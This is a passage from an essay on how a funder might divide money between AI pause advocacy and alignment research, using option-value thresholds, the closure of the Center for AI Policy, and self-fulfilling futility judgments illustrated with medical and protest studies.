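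In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) solved the full version of this problem for a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its running cost plus interest on the cost of entry. It leaves only when the price falls below its running cost minus interest on the cost of exit. Dixit found a significant gap between the two prices even when the sunk costs, which the firm can't recover, were small. Real firms seem to behave this way. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that they stay in business through long periods of losses and don't invest until prices are well above long-run average cost.

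According to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, higher sunk costs tend to widen the band, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty the firm faces. Longer-lasting shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. A congressional recess is therefore a poor reason for a funder to close a group, while a new president who firmly opposes any halt is a much better one.

### What the field loses when a group closes

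The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied the US Congress, stopped most of its work in June 2025 because it ran out of money. It had proposed a law that would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a government office block their release. Although CAIP didn't campaign for a pause, it relied on the same things as a pause campaign, including experienced staff and the trust of congressional offices.

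CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and took until January 2025 to reach its full size of ten. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills. Its lobbyists tried to meet with most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. The full team worked together for about five months before CAIP closed.

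The Center for AI Policy preserved some of this. It kept its network for training young advocates and a service that gives congressional offices confidential comments on bills. It also collected its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. Former staff can also be useful elsewhere. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder who left in 2024, joined the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, according to *Thomas Larsen*, a profile by the research training programme MATS.

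To restart, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) would need at least six months' running costs at about $150,000 a month, or $900,000. The main example above assumes four years' worth. If money were all it needed, the band would narrow to the one in the table's last row, with thresholds of 17% and 23%. But the money wouldn't immediately bring back the staff or their contacts. The original team took 19 months to assemble. A successor with CAIP's documents could probably do it faster, though a year seems optimistic for regaining the trust of senior congressional staff. Some contacts would have been lost anyway, since newly elected members of Congress bring their own staff.

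CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, has said the collapse surprised him. In 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call, but in 2025 funding fell by more than half. He thinks donors read too much into Larsen's departure and had no written criteria for judging advocacy. Green-Lowe says Larsen left because he found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and forecasting.

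Funders gave different reasons for not funding CAIP. Coefficient Giving told Green-Lowe that it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups, partly because their less favourable tax treatment makes money for them scarce. It praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill, and thought other advocacy groups were doing great work. Longview Philanthropy said it had more promising projects than its donors could fund. A former member of CAIP's policy team later came to think that the group's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly, had mattered more than they once thought, but said that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved.

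None of the replies Green-Lowe has published mentions the cost of rebuilding the group. This omission may have been reasonable, because when one of several groups closes, the others can keep up many of the same contacts. The loss would be far greater if the illustrative fund closed every group at once.

The Hugging Face breach came 13 months after CAIP closed. Green-Lowe had said that the group existed to have a bill and a network ready for such a moment, and that advocates had wasted a similar chance in spring 2023 because they had neither. Keeping CAIP open until the breach would have cost about $1.7m, but there is no evidence that doing so would have changed what Congress did next. Dario Amodei's proposed law shares several features with CAIP's, so the main ideas reached the debate without the group.

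### The price of a small core

Suppose the illustrative fund could keep a small core of advocates for $5m a year, enough for about 30 people at CAIP's salaries. They would stay in touch with the most important congressional offices, update draft bills and maintain lists of supporters.

A political opening, when lawmakers become willing to act, is worth as much to an organised field as $200m of alignment work. If the field has to rebuild first, it loses 60% of that value, because the best months pass while it is hiring, and it spends $40m on rebuilding. The calculation is then

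value of an opening with a core = $200m

value without a core = 40% of $200m − $40m = $40m

benefit of having a core = $160m

The core is worth maintaining if the chance of an opening in any one year is more than 5 ÷ 160, or about 3%. The estimates behind this threshold are uncertain, but the threshold stays fairly low when they change.

| Value of an opening (illustrative) | Share lost without a core | Cost of rebuilding | Yearly chance at which a core breaks even |
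|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | 60% | $40m | 3% |
| $200m | 30% | $20m | 6% |
| $100m | 60% | $40m | 5% |
| $50m | 60% | $40m | 10% |

In the last row, rebuilding would cost more than it could recover, so the fund wouldn't attempt it and would lose the whole $50m.

In the study of 98 lobbying campaigns, policy changed on about 8% of stalled issues a year, which gives a rough idea of how often openings occur. At that rate, the core would bring in an average of $12.8m a year for its $5m. But most of those issues involved much less ambitious changes than a worldwide halt to AI development. If openings for a halt are only a third as common, the core isn't worth its cost.

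Even a good advocacy core will often look like a waste of money. If an opening has an 8% chance of coming each year, there is a 43% chance that none comes within ten years, by which time the fund will have spent $50m.

The same argument can't justify the fund's whole $30m advocacy budget. If $5m is enough to keep the field ready, the other $25m has to be justified by what it achieves now. If readiness required all $30m, the yearly chance of an opening would have to be above 19% to justify the spending.

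### Problems with the argument

Alignment teams have option value too. A research group that closes loses its staff and its access to AI companies' models, and a new discovery may later make its work much more valuable. Suppose the fund paid for the core by closing an alignment team, and the expected loss from needing that team again was $2m a year. The core would then have to produce $7m of value a year, and the break-even chance of an opening would rise from 3% to 4.4%. The fund can usually avoid closing a team by slowing the growth of its alignment budget, since $5m is only 7% of that budget.

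Short timelines are a bigger problem. If superintelligence is likely within three years, an opening for a treaty that takes four years to negotiate may be almost worthless. If its value fell to $20m, the core would need a 25% yearly chance of an opening to break even. But a field without a core would have no time to rebuild, so it would lose the entire value of any opening that was still useful. If that value were $100m, a 5% yearly chance would justify the core. Short timelines also make it harder to justify reopening a closed group. With only three years to earn back the $20m cost of rebuilding, the re-entry threshold is about 47%, even without allowing for uncertainty.

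Option value can also become an excuse never to stop funding advocacy. An outside observer can't easily distinguish a fund that is waiting sensibly from one that can't admit defeat. Estimating the option's value helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose the fund thinks the yearly chance of an opening is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Each year without an opening makes the lower figure more plausible, yet the average stays above the 3% break-even for 12 years. Many people expect superintelligence well before then, so a rule that relied only on the absence of openings would hardly differ from a promise to fund advocacy forever.

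The fund therefore needs criteria for closing the core that it can apply before an opening comes. It could require the core to keep regular contact with a fixed number of senior congressional offices, and replace or close the core if it misses that target two years in a row. An actual opening is a better test. If one comes and lawmakers do nothing they wouldn't have done without the core, the fund should sharply reduce its $200m estimate.

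A weak core may be worse than none if lawmakers distrust it when the opening comes. Suppose a discredited core would leave the field $80m worse off than no core. If the core has a 25% chance of being discredited, its expected benefit falls from $160m to $100m per opening, and the break-even chance of an opening rises to 5%. At a 50% risk, the break-even chance is 12.5%. Above a risk of about 67%, the core would not be justified however likely an opening was.

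Advocates can lose lawmakers' trust without doing anything wrong. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations, but lawmakers who hear both names will probably blame each for the other's mistakes. More skilled political actors could also take over a movement. Some critics of pause campaigns compare this risk to the history of the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which the government set up to restrain the railways and which the railways arguably used to suppress competition. Large AI companies could similarly support a "pause" law that stopped everyone else. A core group of advocates with a specific written proposal could more easily show that such a law was not what it had asked for.

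These risks are a reason to choose the core carefully, even if the fund has to pay more for it. The fund should be especially wary of rescuing a group that every other large donor has turned down, because donors who know of serious problems often keep them private. Before committing, the fund's staff could confidentially ask congressional aides in both parties whom they would call after an AI disaster.

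### What to do between the thresholds

In the main example, q starts at 30%, above the 10% threshold for closing staffed groups and below the 37% threshold for starting new ones, so the fund should do neither. Under the logarithmic formula, the fund would add $10m to advocacy, where the next dollar does about 1.5 times as much good as it would in alignment. But a new group with the same start-up costs would have to do 1.84 times as much good to justify the risk of having to close it.

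Spending that the fund can stop and restart freely has no option value, so the band doesn't apply to it. Advertising, travel and one-off events should follow the ordinary 20% break-even. If q falls to 15%, the fund should cut its advertising and keep its lobbyists. If q falls below 10%, it should close most of the staffed groups as well but keep the $5m core, as long as the yearly chance of an opening stays above 3%. The core can outlast the other groups because it is small and would be much more expensive to lose.

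Even if the fund stops expansion, it could promise the remaining groups a year's notice before ending their grants, so that they don't have to survive from month to month. When CAIP appealed for help in May 2025, it had about $150,000 in reserve, enough for roughly five weeks. A year's notice would give staff a reason to stay and other donors time to take over, and it would make a sudden chain of closures less likely.

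New money should go to work that would be useful whether or not a halt becomes possible. CAIP's model law, for example, would have set security rules for the largest data centres, helped the government hire technical experts and required wholesalers to report large sales of AI chips. Green-Lowe pointed out that without such preparations, a government that decided to halt advanced AI research would need at least several months before it could start giving orders to companies. If no halt came, the same records and experts would still help enforce export controls or investigate an accident.

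Some jobs also keep both options open. An engineer who works on inspecting data centres can brief lawmakers during a political opening and do research the rest of the time. If the fund hired several such people now, it could move them between advocacy and alignment later without closing anything.

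## When a judgment of futility makes itself true

A futility judgment is the conclusion that further effort on a goal cannot change the result. A funder who leaves a campaign because of such a judgment may help cause the failure she expects, since officials, donors and volunteers hear what large funders think and some of them act on it. The thresholds so far leave out this effect because they treat the chance of a pause as a fact about politics that the illustrative fund's staff try to estimate from outside.

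In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined the term as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example is an invented bank in 1932 that has plenty of money until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses because no bank can repay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the collapse as proof that they were right, which Merton called a "reign of error". Because the belief has to be false at the start, a forecast that a campaign will fail is not self-fulfilling if the campaign was going to fail anyway, however many people act on the forecast.

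### How a forecast can empty a campaign

Applied to a pause, the argument rests on these premises:

- The chance of a pause depends on how much effort donors, volunteers and officials put into it.
- People put in more effort when they think a pause is more likely.
- When a respected person or funder publicly calls a pause hopeless, many people come to think it less likely.

Suppose ten funders contribute equally to a campaign. Its chance of success is 5% plus two percentage points for each funder who stays. Each stays only if she expects that chance, counting her own contribution, to be at least 15%. If all ten stay, the chance is 25% and nobody wants to leave. If all ten have left, the chance is 5%, and a funder who came back alone would raise it to only 7%, so nobody returns. Both outcomes are stable, even though the politicians are the same in each.

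A funder who expects at least four others to stay will stay too, because the campaign has a 15% chance of success with five funders. If she expects only three others to stay, she will leave. An expert who announced that the campaign had a 5% chance would be wrong if the funders ignored him, but if they all believed him, they would leave and his estimate would become correct.

However, these funders mistakenly look at p, the probability of success, instead of Δp, the amount their own money adds to it. Each of them adds two points whether the others stay or go. If two points are worth more than a funder's money would achieve in alignment, she should stay even if she is the last one left. If the funders all stay for this reason, the collapse never starts.

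Funders who compare marginal returns can still all decline to fund a campaign because the others do, but only if each one's effect depends in a particular way on how many others contribute. In every row below, the campaign's chance of success is 5% with no funders and 25% with ten, and a funder pays only if she raises that chance by at least two percentage points.

| Illustrative case | Added by the first funder (points) | Added by the tenth (points) | What happens after all ten leave |
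|---|---|---|---|
| Every funder adds the same | 2 | 2 | All ten return |
| Each adds more than the one before | 0.2 | 3.8 | Nobody returns alone |
| Each adds less than the one before | 6.3 | 1.0 | Three return |

Only the second row has a trap, and that trap requires something like a critical mass. With diminishing returns, each donor who leaves makes the next dollar more valuable to the campaign, so a scare among donors partly corrects itself. The illustrative fund's logarithmic formula assumes diminishing returns, so losing money alone probably wouldn't make a pause hopeless.

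Donors can also treat other people's exits as evidence against a campaign, as Jason Green-Lowe thinks they did when a co-founder left the Center for AI Policy. If each donor assumes that the last one to leave had a good reason, a few exits can lead the rest to leave too, even when diminishing returns make further donations more valuable as others withdraw.

A fund can mislead itself in a similar way. The illustrative staff expect visible progress in 15% of quarters if politics is responsive. Suppose they cut the advocacy budget, advocates ask for fewer hearings, and that figure drops to 8%. A quarter without visible progress is now much weaker evidence that politics is unresponsive. After four such quarters, the staff should lower q, the estimated chance that politics is responsive, from 30% to about 27%. If they forget to replace the 15% in their calculation, they will lower q to 22% and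 mistake the effects of their own cut for evidence that it was right.

### Patients whose doctors gave up early

Doctors face this problem when they decide whether to withdraw life support. Patients usually die once it is withdrawn, so an overly pessimistic prognosis looks correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect at best an extremely poor recovery, and they and his family agree to let him die. Their decision may well be right, but nobody will find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

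Becker (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, examined 87 patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. In a statistical model that included withdrawal, no other variable helped predict the outcome. Neurologists and neurosurgeons who judged sample cases also tended to be too pessimistic. But doctors withdraw support mainly from patients they think are dying, so these figures can't show how many of the 23 would have lived with continued support.

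A later study, *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015), enrolled 109 patients with reduced consciousness at five American hospitals, whose doctors planned to give them full treatment for at least five days. A standard score based on age, consciousness and the size and location of the bleeding predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20% did. Patients with worse scores were still more likely to die, so the score ranked them correctly but overstated the risk for all of them.

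Many of the patients who survived were left disabled. After 90 days, 27% of the patients had died and 21% were bedridden and needed constant help. Another 21% had moderately severe disabilities, and 30% could at least walk without another person's help.

The gap between 50% and 20% probably overstates the harm done by giving up early. Morgenstern and colleagues had no randomized comparison group. They also left out 148 patients whose families or doctors had ruled out resuscitation within the first days, and those patients were older and less conscious than the ones in the study. The score adjusts for severity, which removes some but not all of this bias. The score was also more than ten years old, and intensive care had improved since.

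Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016), in *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. Of their 383 patients, 26 died after doctors withdrew life support. The researchers used a model built from the patients who had received full treatment to estimate how the 26 would have fared with it. The median estimates were a 35% chance of dying in hospital and a 98% chance of being dead or severely disabled a year later. So withdrawing life support probably shortened many of these lives but deprived few patients of a good recovery.

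That distinction matters to a funder because continued advocacy might keep producing hearings, sympathetic speeches and mild laws without bringing effective delay any closer. Pessimists could then be wrong that the campaign would die out but still right that it wouldn't achieve its goal.

The medical evidence shows that experts can be too pessimistic and that their own decisions can hide the mistake, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens in politics. Patients nearly always die after life support is withdrawn, whereas a government could still adopt a pause after every advocacy group had closed, perhaps because of another accident like the Hugging Face breach. Researchers can also compare many similar patients, but they have only one AI race to observe.

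Another hospital result may apply better to funding decisions. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a large California study which found that patients were more likely to die in hospitals that often issued early do-not-resuscitate orders, even if they had no such order. Those hospitals may have differed in other ways, but general pessimism could also have made staff try less hard with every patient. A donor who keeps funding a campaign she openly calls hopeless could likewise lead its staff to try less hard.

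### Protesters who expected others to turn out

The weakest premise is that people try harder when success looks more likely. In two field experiments, people were less likely to join a protest when they expected more others to go.

In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied 1,234 university students before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on July 1, 2016. A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the others would. The day before it, the researchers told a random two-thirds of them that 17% of those surveyed were planning to attend. That was lower than some students had guessed and higher than others had.

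| Students' first guess | Effect of the news on expected turnout (points) | Marched without the news | Marched after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 17% | −9.5 | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Below 17% | +4.5 | 3.5% | 1.4% |

Learning that fewer people would come made students more likely to march. Yet the same students thought larger protests were more likely to succeed, so the news should also have made them less hopeful. Only 37 students reported marching, and the fall in the second row is weakly significant.

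A larger experiment in Germany found a similar effect. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the global climate strike of September 2019, and also used randomly assigned information to shift expectations of turnout. On average, each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a person's chance of taking part by 0.67 percentage points. About 11% reported joining their local protest, so this result is based on many more protesters than the one from Hong Kong.

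Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for several explanations. People may feel less needed in a large crowd or fear that it will provoke the police, and going to a small protest may do more to show friends that they are committed. Fear of the police hardly applies to American donors, but the feeling of being needed does, so a donor who hears that others are leaving may give more.

Neither experiment tested how people respond to being told that the cause itself is hopeless. Someone who hears that few people will come may go because they feel needed, but they don't have that reason if they believe nothing can work. Cantoni and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on Hong Kong's long-running movement and partly free politics. In a single protest that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat, people may be more willing to join when they expect others to.

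Lawmakers are probably closer to that second case. A senator who sponsors a halt alone takes a political risk for almost no gain, while the fiftieth sponsor risks much less. Lawmakers waiting for one another is therefore a greater danger for a funder than volunteers losing heart. If a respected insider publicly says a pause is impossible, lawmakers have a good excuse to keep waiting.

### Claims that a pause cannot happen

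Others besides Dario Amodei call a pause infeasible. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a main contributor at Anima Labs, who expects any pause to break down. Some of antra's reasons depend more than others on what people expect.

- The reward for cheating would be enormous, and cheating would be hard to detect. A secret superweapon deters nobody, but a secret AI system is useful every day.
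- A large amount of computing power is already untracked. Any serious threat of regulation would raise its price on the black market and scatter it further.
- Lobbyists and politicians would spoil the law. Even on an optimistic view, antra sees a 50% chance that rules passed after an accident would be bad ones that permanently damage the prospects for alignment.

The amount of untracked computing power doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a pause. If it is large enough to train dangerous systems, more confidence among advocates won't help. The temptation to cheat depends partly on expectations, because a government that thinks its rival will cheat has more reason to cheat too. Pessimism about the quality of the law may be the most self-fulfilling of the three judgments. If people who understand AI expect bad legislation and stay away, lobbyists will write more of it.

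Antra argues that any one of these weaknesses is enough to make a pause infeasible, but whether it is depends on how long the pause has to last. Antra estimates that governments could regulate the training of new models for three or four years at most before someone defected. In Gan's model, a one-year halt at the right time removes most of the risk. If both are right, a pause could be worth winning even if it later fails in the way antra predicts.

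The supporter became more wary and agreed that a pause before any further disaster was probably neither feasible nor useful, but still wanted a slowdown that governments plan in advance. Judgments of futility spread when individual advocates are persuaded in this way. Such a judgment would be a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the arguments for it were wrong. Some alignment researchers also hope to convince their colleagues that a pause is unlikely so that more of them will work on alignment. If they succeed, a pause will become somewhat less likely.

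Katja Grace answered earlier claims of this kind in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which Dickens recommends for its longer list of objections and replies. Grace argued that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down without thinking hard about how to do it. She also noted that societies have held back other valuable technologies, such as human cloning. But cloning never had AI's potential for profit or military power, so the comparison shows only that restraint is possible in principle.

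The leading AI companies have also never tried to pause together, so there is no failed attempt to learn from, and the White House accord doesn't commit them to a joint pause. The chance of success is therefore very uncertain, though not necessarily high.

### Talk of a race

Merton's examples include two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms to defend itself, the other sees this as preparation for an attack, and the belief helps to bring on the war.

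Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race works the same way. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Vice President JD Vance has raised the fear that a pause could leave Americans under the power of Chinese AI. Chinese officials can reasonably take such statements, and the investment that follows, as signs of hostile intent. When they respond by investing more, American officials see evidence that the race was already real.

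If this is right, talk of a race makes a pause less likely both by making countries compete harder and by convincing people that the competition can't stop. But Arbel and Tokson argue this without measuring how much of the spending comes from rivalry. Companies would still have commercial reasons to hurry even if politicians stopped talking about a race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations alone keep a race going only when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, a voluntary pause really is hopeless, and advocates would be wrong to blame its failure on defeatism.

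### Calling alignment hopeless

Alignment research can suffer from the same problem. If well-known researchers call it hopeless, students choose other subjects, donors move their money, and progress slows. Dickens responds to the claim that good regulation is infeasible partly by arguing that solving alignment looks even less feasible. He thinks researchers know enough about alignment to be fairly confident that they are nowhere near solving it, while it is less clear what good regulation would take.

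Pessimism about alignment research can drive researchers away, which makes people less likely to find a way to control a superintelligent system in time, but it doesn't change whether such a method exists. Pessimism about a pause can make the pause itself harder to achieve, because a pause consists of decisions by governments and companies that depend partly on what they expect of each other. A false judgment of futility can therefore probably do more damage to a campaign than to a research field of the same size. A research field can still collapse if it needs a minimum number of people, for example because experienced researchers have to train new ones.

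Funders can estimate how much harm a discouraging message does. In the illustrative fund, $10m of advocacy raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.072 points. If that campaign told everyone that alignment was hopeless and so reduced total alignment work by a fifth, the loss would cancel the gain. Similarly, $10m of alignment work raises the chance by 0.047 points, but that gain would disappear if its supporters called a pause impossible and reduced total advocacy by about a fifth.

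Pause advocates don't need to call alignment hopeless, since a pause is more valuable if researchers can use the extra time. Alignment researchers can likewise ask for money without claiming that governments will never act.

### A defence for any failing campaign

But any losing campaign can use this argument. Its leaders can claim that they would have won if donors had believed in them, and no result can prove them wrong. As the campaign does worse, more donors leave, which gives the leaders more to blame on defeatism, so a funder who accepted the argument would never have a reason to stop giving.

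The staff should give the excuse a probability, like any other explanation. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the ten-funder story is true, so that keeping all ten raises the campaign's chance of success from 5% to 25%, and a 70% chance that the chance of success stays at 5% whatever anyone does. Keeping all ten funders then adds six percentage points on average, or 0.6 points per funder. If each funder could add the equivalent of one point by paying for alignment research instead, they should all leave, even though they might be abandoning a campaign that they could have saved together.

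The staff also should not inflate their published estimate to keep other donors from leaving, because donors would eventually notice and then ignore the fund's good news as well. It is better to publish an honest account of what the estimate depends on. Saying "We think our next $10m will do more in alignment" gives other donors much less reason to panic than saying "a pause is impossible", and it is usually closer to what the staff know.

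### Telling real futility from self-made futility

A single forecast that a pause has a 5% chance doesn't show whether the campaign is hopeless or the chance is low because everybody is about to leave. The staff should make two forecasts, one assuming continued effort and one assuming no effort. If the forecasts are 25% and 5%, continued effort is worth a great deal and the danger is that people will leave. If they are 6% and 5%, continued effort adds much less.

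The fund can test only one of these forecasts, because it can't both stay and leave. Hospitals learn most about the accuracy of a poor prognosis from patients who keep receiving treatment despite it. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes one hospital that followed such patients for a long time after cardiac arrest and found no unexpected late recovery, which is good evidence that its doctors had not been causing the failures they predicted.

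The fund could copy this by continuing in some places and not in others. Suppose it has a list of 40 congressional offices and randomly picks 20 for regular briefings. If briefings work, the staff expect 30% of the briefed offices to take some public step within a year, such as co-sponsoring a bill. If briefings don't work, the staff expect 10%, the same as in the other offices. These figures are illustrative.

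| Briefed offices that act | Chance that briefings work, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 90% |
| 4 of 20 | 38% |
| 2 of 20 | 4% |

The fund could learn more from one year of this than from several years of waiting for Congress to act. The real evidence would be weaker than the table implies, because offices follow their party leaders and talk to each other. Winning a co-sponsor also falls far short of winning a halt. But if a campaign can't persuade any office it briefs, it will struggle to blame the result on other people's pessimism.

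The more people will follow a funder, the more careful she needs to be. In the ten-funder example, one exit lowers the chance of success from 25% to 23%. If five others follow, the chance drops to 13% and the last four leave as well. Someone who gives $1,000 and tells nobody can ignore this problem, but Coefficient Giving can't, because it supplies more than half the field's money. The illustrative fund is an extreme case because when it leaves, the whole field leaves. Donors who follow a large funder into alignment will still do some good there, but most lawmakers and volunteers who give up on a pause won't become alignment researchers, so their effort is lost.

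Large funders can reduce the danger by withdrawing in stages. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before withdrawing treatment after a severe brain injury, because early prognoses are so uncertain. The illustrative fund could cut advocacy by $5m at a time and wait two quarters between cuts. If the campaign's results fell sharply after the first cut, the fund would have learned that the money was working and could stop cutting before it lost any group that would be expensive to rebuild. Steady results would be weaker evidence, since old contacts and half-finished bills can keep a campaign going for a while.

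The ten funders in the example could instead each pledge to stay if at least four others made the same pledge. Nobody would risk being left alone, and if fewer than five signed, they would all know that the campaign lacked support. This fits Merton's view that a self-fulfilling belief ends only when people stop acting on it. He doubted that education alone could achieve that. His evidence was that white trade unionists had shut out Black workers as strikebreakers, which left many of them little work except strikebreaking, and that the strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions let them in. Working inspections would probably do more for a pause than another campaign telling governments to trust each other.

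Futility is real when the obstacle would remain even if everyone believed in success and acted accordingly. If developers can train dangerous AI on computers that no inspector can find, a treaty based on counting chips won't hold. If superintelligence is a year away and an agreement would take four, more enthusiasm won't produce the agreement in time. If China kept refusing an equal offer after the United States had slowed down first, that would also be strong evidence of futility.

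Even then, the fund should limit the conclusion to the plan that failed. If a treaty can't be ready in time, a domestic waiting period may still be possible, because it needs no foreign inspectors. The fund also doesn't have to prove that advocacy is useless before leaving it. Moving the whole illustrative $30m to alignment would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.12 points. The move would do more good than staying if ending all advocacy would lower the probability of effective delay by less than about 0.3 points, counting everyone who would give up as a result.
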